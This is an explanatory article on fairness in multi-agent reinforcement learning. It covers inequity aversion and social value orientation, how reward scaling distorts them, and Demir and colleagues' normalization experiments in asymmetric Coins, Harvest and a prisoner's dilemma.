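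In these games, all agents earn the same reward for the same event. For the two robots, changing the units of one agent's reward can change which outcomes the other's reward favors. We set α to 0.5 and β to 0.25 and apply the formula to the returns.

| Joint policy | Agent 1's utility, crates | Agent 1's utility, bottles |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 |
| A | 7.75 | 10 |
| B | 5.25 | −6 |
| C | 1 | −17 |

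When agent 2's reward counts bottles, agent 1 is 24 points behind under B and 38 behind under C, so it would prefer both robots to stand idle. Agent 2's units therefore affect agent 1's preferences as well as the designer's ranking of the policies. Adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change those preferences, because it cancels out of the differences, and multiplying both by the same positive factor only scales the whole utility.

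### Social value orientation

McKee and colleagues use a different comparison, based on how psychologists describe people's concern for others. Agent i's reward angle is

θ_i = arctan(average reward of the others / r_i),

and the agent maximizes

U_i = r_i − w·|θ_target − θ_i|.

An agent with a target angle of 0° prefers that the others get nothing relative to itself, and one with a target of 45° prefers equal rewards. As in Hughes and colleagues' method, the agent compares smoothed rewards.

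Multiplying everybody's rewards by the same factor doesn't change the angle, as McKee and colleagues note. But it does change the angle's relative weight in the agent's utility. For example, doubling all the rewards doubles r_i and leaves the penalty as it was, so the angle counts for relatively less.

Changing the scale or zero point of the rewards changes the angle. Under B, agent 1's angle is arctan(3/6), or about 27°. It becomes about 79° if agent 2's reward counts bottles, and about −27° if the designer subtracts 4 from both returns. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the ranges that psychologists use to classify people as prosocial (22.45° to 57.15°), altruistic (above 57.15°) or competitive (below −12.04°). For the same 6 parcels, agent 1 would therefore be classified as prosocial with the original rewards, altruistic when agent 2's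 reward counts bottles, and competitive after the subtraction.

### Asymmetric Coins and Harvest

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested what happens when agents trained with these methods have different reward scales. They used two games:

- In Coins, a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. Cooperating means taking only one's own coins.
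- In Harvest, ten agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and the apples regrow only if enough others remain nearby. Agents can also zap one another, which removes the target for 25 steps.

In the asymmetric versions, low-reward agents get 0.5 points per item and high-reward agents get 1.5. The penalties in Coins change in proportion, to 1 point for a low-reward agent and 3 for a high-reward one. Each agent's rewards are therefore the standard ones multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5. This rescaling gives a selfish agent no reason to behave differently, but it may distort how a welfare function compares the agents.

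Two further versions change what actions do. In one, half the agents in Harvest can zap over a wider area. In the other, when a "spawn-biased" agent in Coins takes the other agent's coin, only the spawn-biased agent's coins appear for the next 25 steps.

Demir and colleagues compare smoothed rewards after rescaling each to the agent's own range:

ê_i(t) = (e_i(t) − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

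The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far. Using them removes the factors of 0.5 and 1.5 and keeps the normalized values between 0 and 1, so the reward angle can't be negative. If the values could be negative, an agent that gains 5 while the others lose 5 would have the same angle, −45°, as one that loses 5 while the others gain 5.

However, a range based on experience can hide a reward gap that other agents caused. If they keep zapping one agent so that its smoothed reward never exceeds 2, that agent scores 1 when it reaches 2, just as an agent left alone scores 1 when it reaches 10.

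Demir and colleagues also multiplied the weights on the social terms by a different factor for each type of agent, to hold more influential agents to a higher standard. They replaced full knowledge of everyone's rewards with local feedback, in which agents observe how visible agents are doing and pass on what they know about the rest.

### What the agents learned

The baselines were agents without a social term, agents with ordinary inequity aversion, and agents with an ordinary social value orientation of 45°. All learned independently using deep Q-learning, and Demir and colleagues ran each set-up ten times.

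| Method | Coins, unequal rewards | Harvest, unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No social term | Agents took coins of both colours and averaged about zero | Agents depleted the apples, and low-reward agents zapped more |
| Inequity aversion | Some cooperation, less from the high-reward agent | Low-reward agents stopped moving, and high-reward agents took the remaining apples |
| Inequity aversion with all three changes | Both agents took only their own coins | Both types collected apples, with less zapping |
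| Value orientation | Little better than no social term | High-reward agents spent more time out of the game |
| Value orientation with all three changes | Mostly own coins and higher returns | The gap in time out of the game disappeared |

In Harvest, low-reward agents earned a third as much per apple as high-reward agents, so ordinary inequity aversion penalized them heavily for being behind. Demir and colleagues believe that this penalty made the low-reward agents stop moving. Agent 1 preferred to stand idle once agent 2's reward counted bottles, which shows how a difference in units can have that effect.

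With ordinary value orientation, low-reward and high-reward agents zapped equally often, but high-reward agents were out of the game more. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward agents to narrow the gap. This is plausible, but the reported totals don't show who hit whom, and high-reward agents may also have hit one another.

The modified methods also did better in the games where actions differed. With ordinary inequity aversion, agents with the wider zap did better than standard agents, and the modified version eliminated this difference. In Coins with the spawn-biased agent, agents trained with the modified methods learned to cooperate faster.

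### Three changes tested together

Demir and colleagues did not test normalization on its own, since every modified agent has all three changes. In their appendix, they check that the asymmetric games are still social dilemmas, list the settings, and show that the ranges settle quickly during training.

In Coins each agent sees the whole grid, so local feedback can't explain the improvement there, which leaves normalization and the weights. With inequity aversion, the extra weight was 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward one. With value orientation, it was 2 and 6. Dividing these by the reward factors of 0.5 and 1.5 gives 8 for both agents in the first case and 4 for both in the second, so fairness had the same weight for both agents relative to their own rewards. Together, normalization and the weights turned the asymmetric game back into a symmetric one, with each agent's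 rewards only multiplied by a constant. The return of cooperation is therefore unsurprising, though stronger social terms may also have helped.

In Harvest, the inequity-aversion weights were 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward agents, or 8 and 4 after dividing by the reward factors. The value-orientation weights were 1 and 1.5, or 2 and 1 after the same division. Relative to their rewards, high-reward agents therefore had half the social pressure of low-reward agents, the opposite of what Demir and colleagues intended. Local feedback also matters in Harvest because agents see only part of the map.

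The version of Harvest with unequal zapping is the clearest reason not to credit everything to normalization. The appendix shows no clear difference between the two types' reward ranges in that game, so correcting for different ranges can't have closed the gap between the types. The extra weights, the local feedback or the overall change in the size of the social term must have closed it.

### Five extra years in prison

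Demir and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to explain why they normalize. In it, agent j has a prior conviction that adds 5 years to any sentence. Each entry gives agent i's result, then agent j's.

| Choices | Years in prison, as negative rewards | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only i cooperates | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Only j cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
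| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If agent j betrays a cooperating agent i, agent j still gets 5 years and agent i gets 3. An inequity-averse agent that compared the raw numbers would treat agent j as worse off. After normalization, agent i is worse off, because agent j got its best possible result and agent i got its worst.

But the normalized table also shows the two prisoners as equally well off when both cooperate, although one serves 1 year and the other 6. The entries would be the same even if the prior conviction added 50 years. A year in prison is the same length for both, so the gap in the original numbers is real. Normalized returns are therefore a bad measure of who is worse off, even though they measure well who exploited whom.

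Demir and colleagues also compare their approach to progressive taxation, under which people who earn more pay a larger share of their income. That comparison counts against normalization, because a tax office can apply higher rates to higher incomes only if it knows everyone's income in the same currency. If it rescaled each person's income relative to that person's own lowest and highest incomes, a rich person and a poor person in the middle of their ranges would appear to earn the same.

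### Telling an artefact from a disadvantage

A useful test is whether the designer could remove the gap by editing only the reward function. Counting crates instead of bottles changes agent 2's return without moving any bottles, so that gap is an artefact. Deleting the 5 extra years from agent j's reward would not shorten agent j's time in prison, so that gap is real.

The factors of 0.5 and 1.5 in Coins and Harvest are artefacts under the test if they are only numbers in a program. If they represent wages, with one worker getting $0.50 per item and another $1.50, the gap is a real disadvantage for the lower-paid worker. The agents would behave the same way in both cases, so only someone who knows what the points stand for can tell the cases apart.

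If the rewards have a known common unit, such as the dollars that customers paid in the earlier example, the designer should convert them to that unit instead of normalizing. The prisoners' rewards need no conversion.

Counting events separately from rewards also helps. Mohamed and colleagues' apple counts show that the agents divided the apples about equally even though their returns differed by a factor of two. In Harvest with unequal zapping, apple counts can be compared across agents because every apple is worth 1 point to everyone, and steps spent out of the game can be compared too. If standard agents spend more steps out of the game, they are worse off in that respect, whatever their normalized rewards.

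A designer can train the agents on normalized rewards, to keep them from punishing a cooperating partner, and judge the outcome in years, dollars or apples. If nobody knows what the reward points stand for, the designer can still report each agent's return separately, but an equality score for the group would have no clear meaning.
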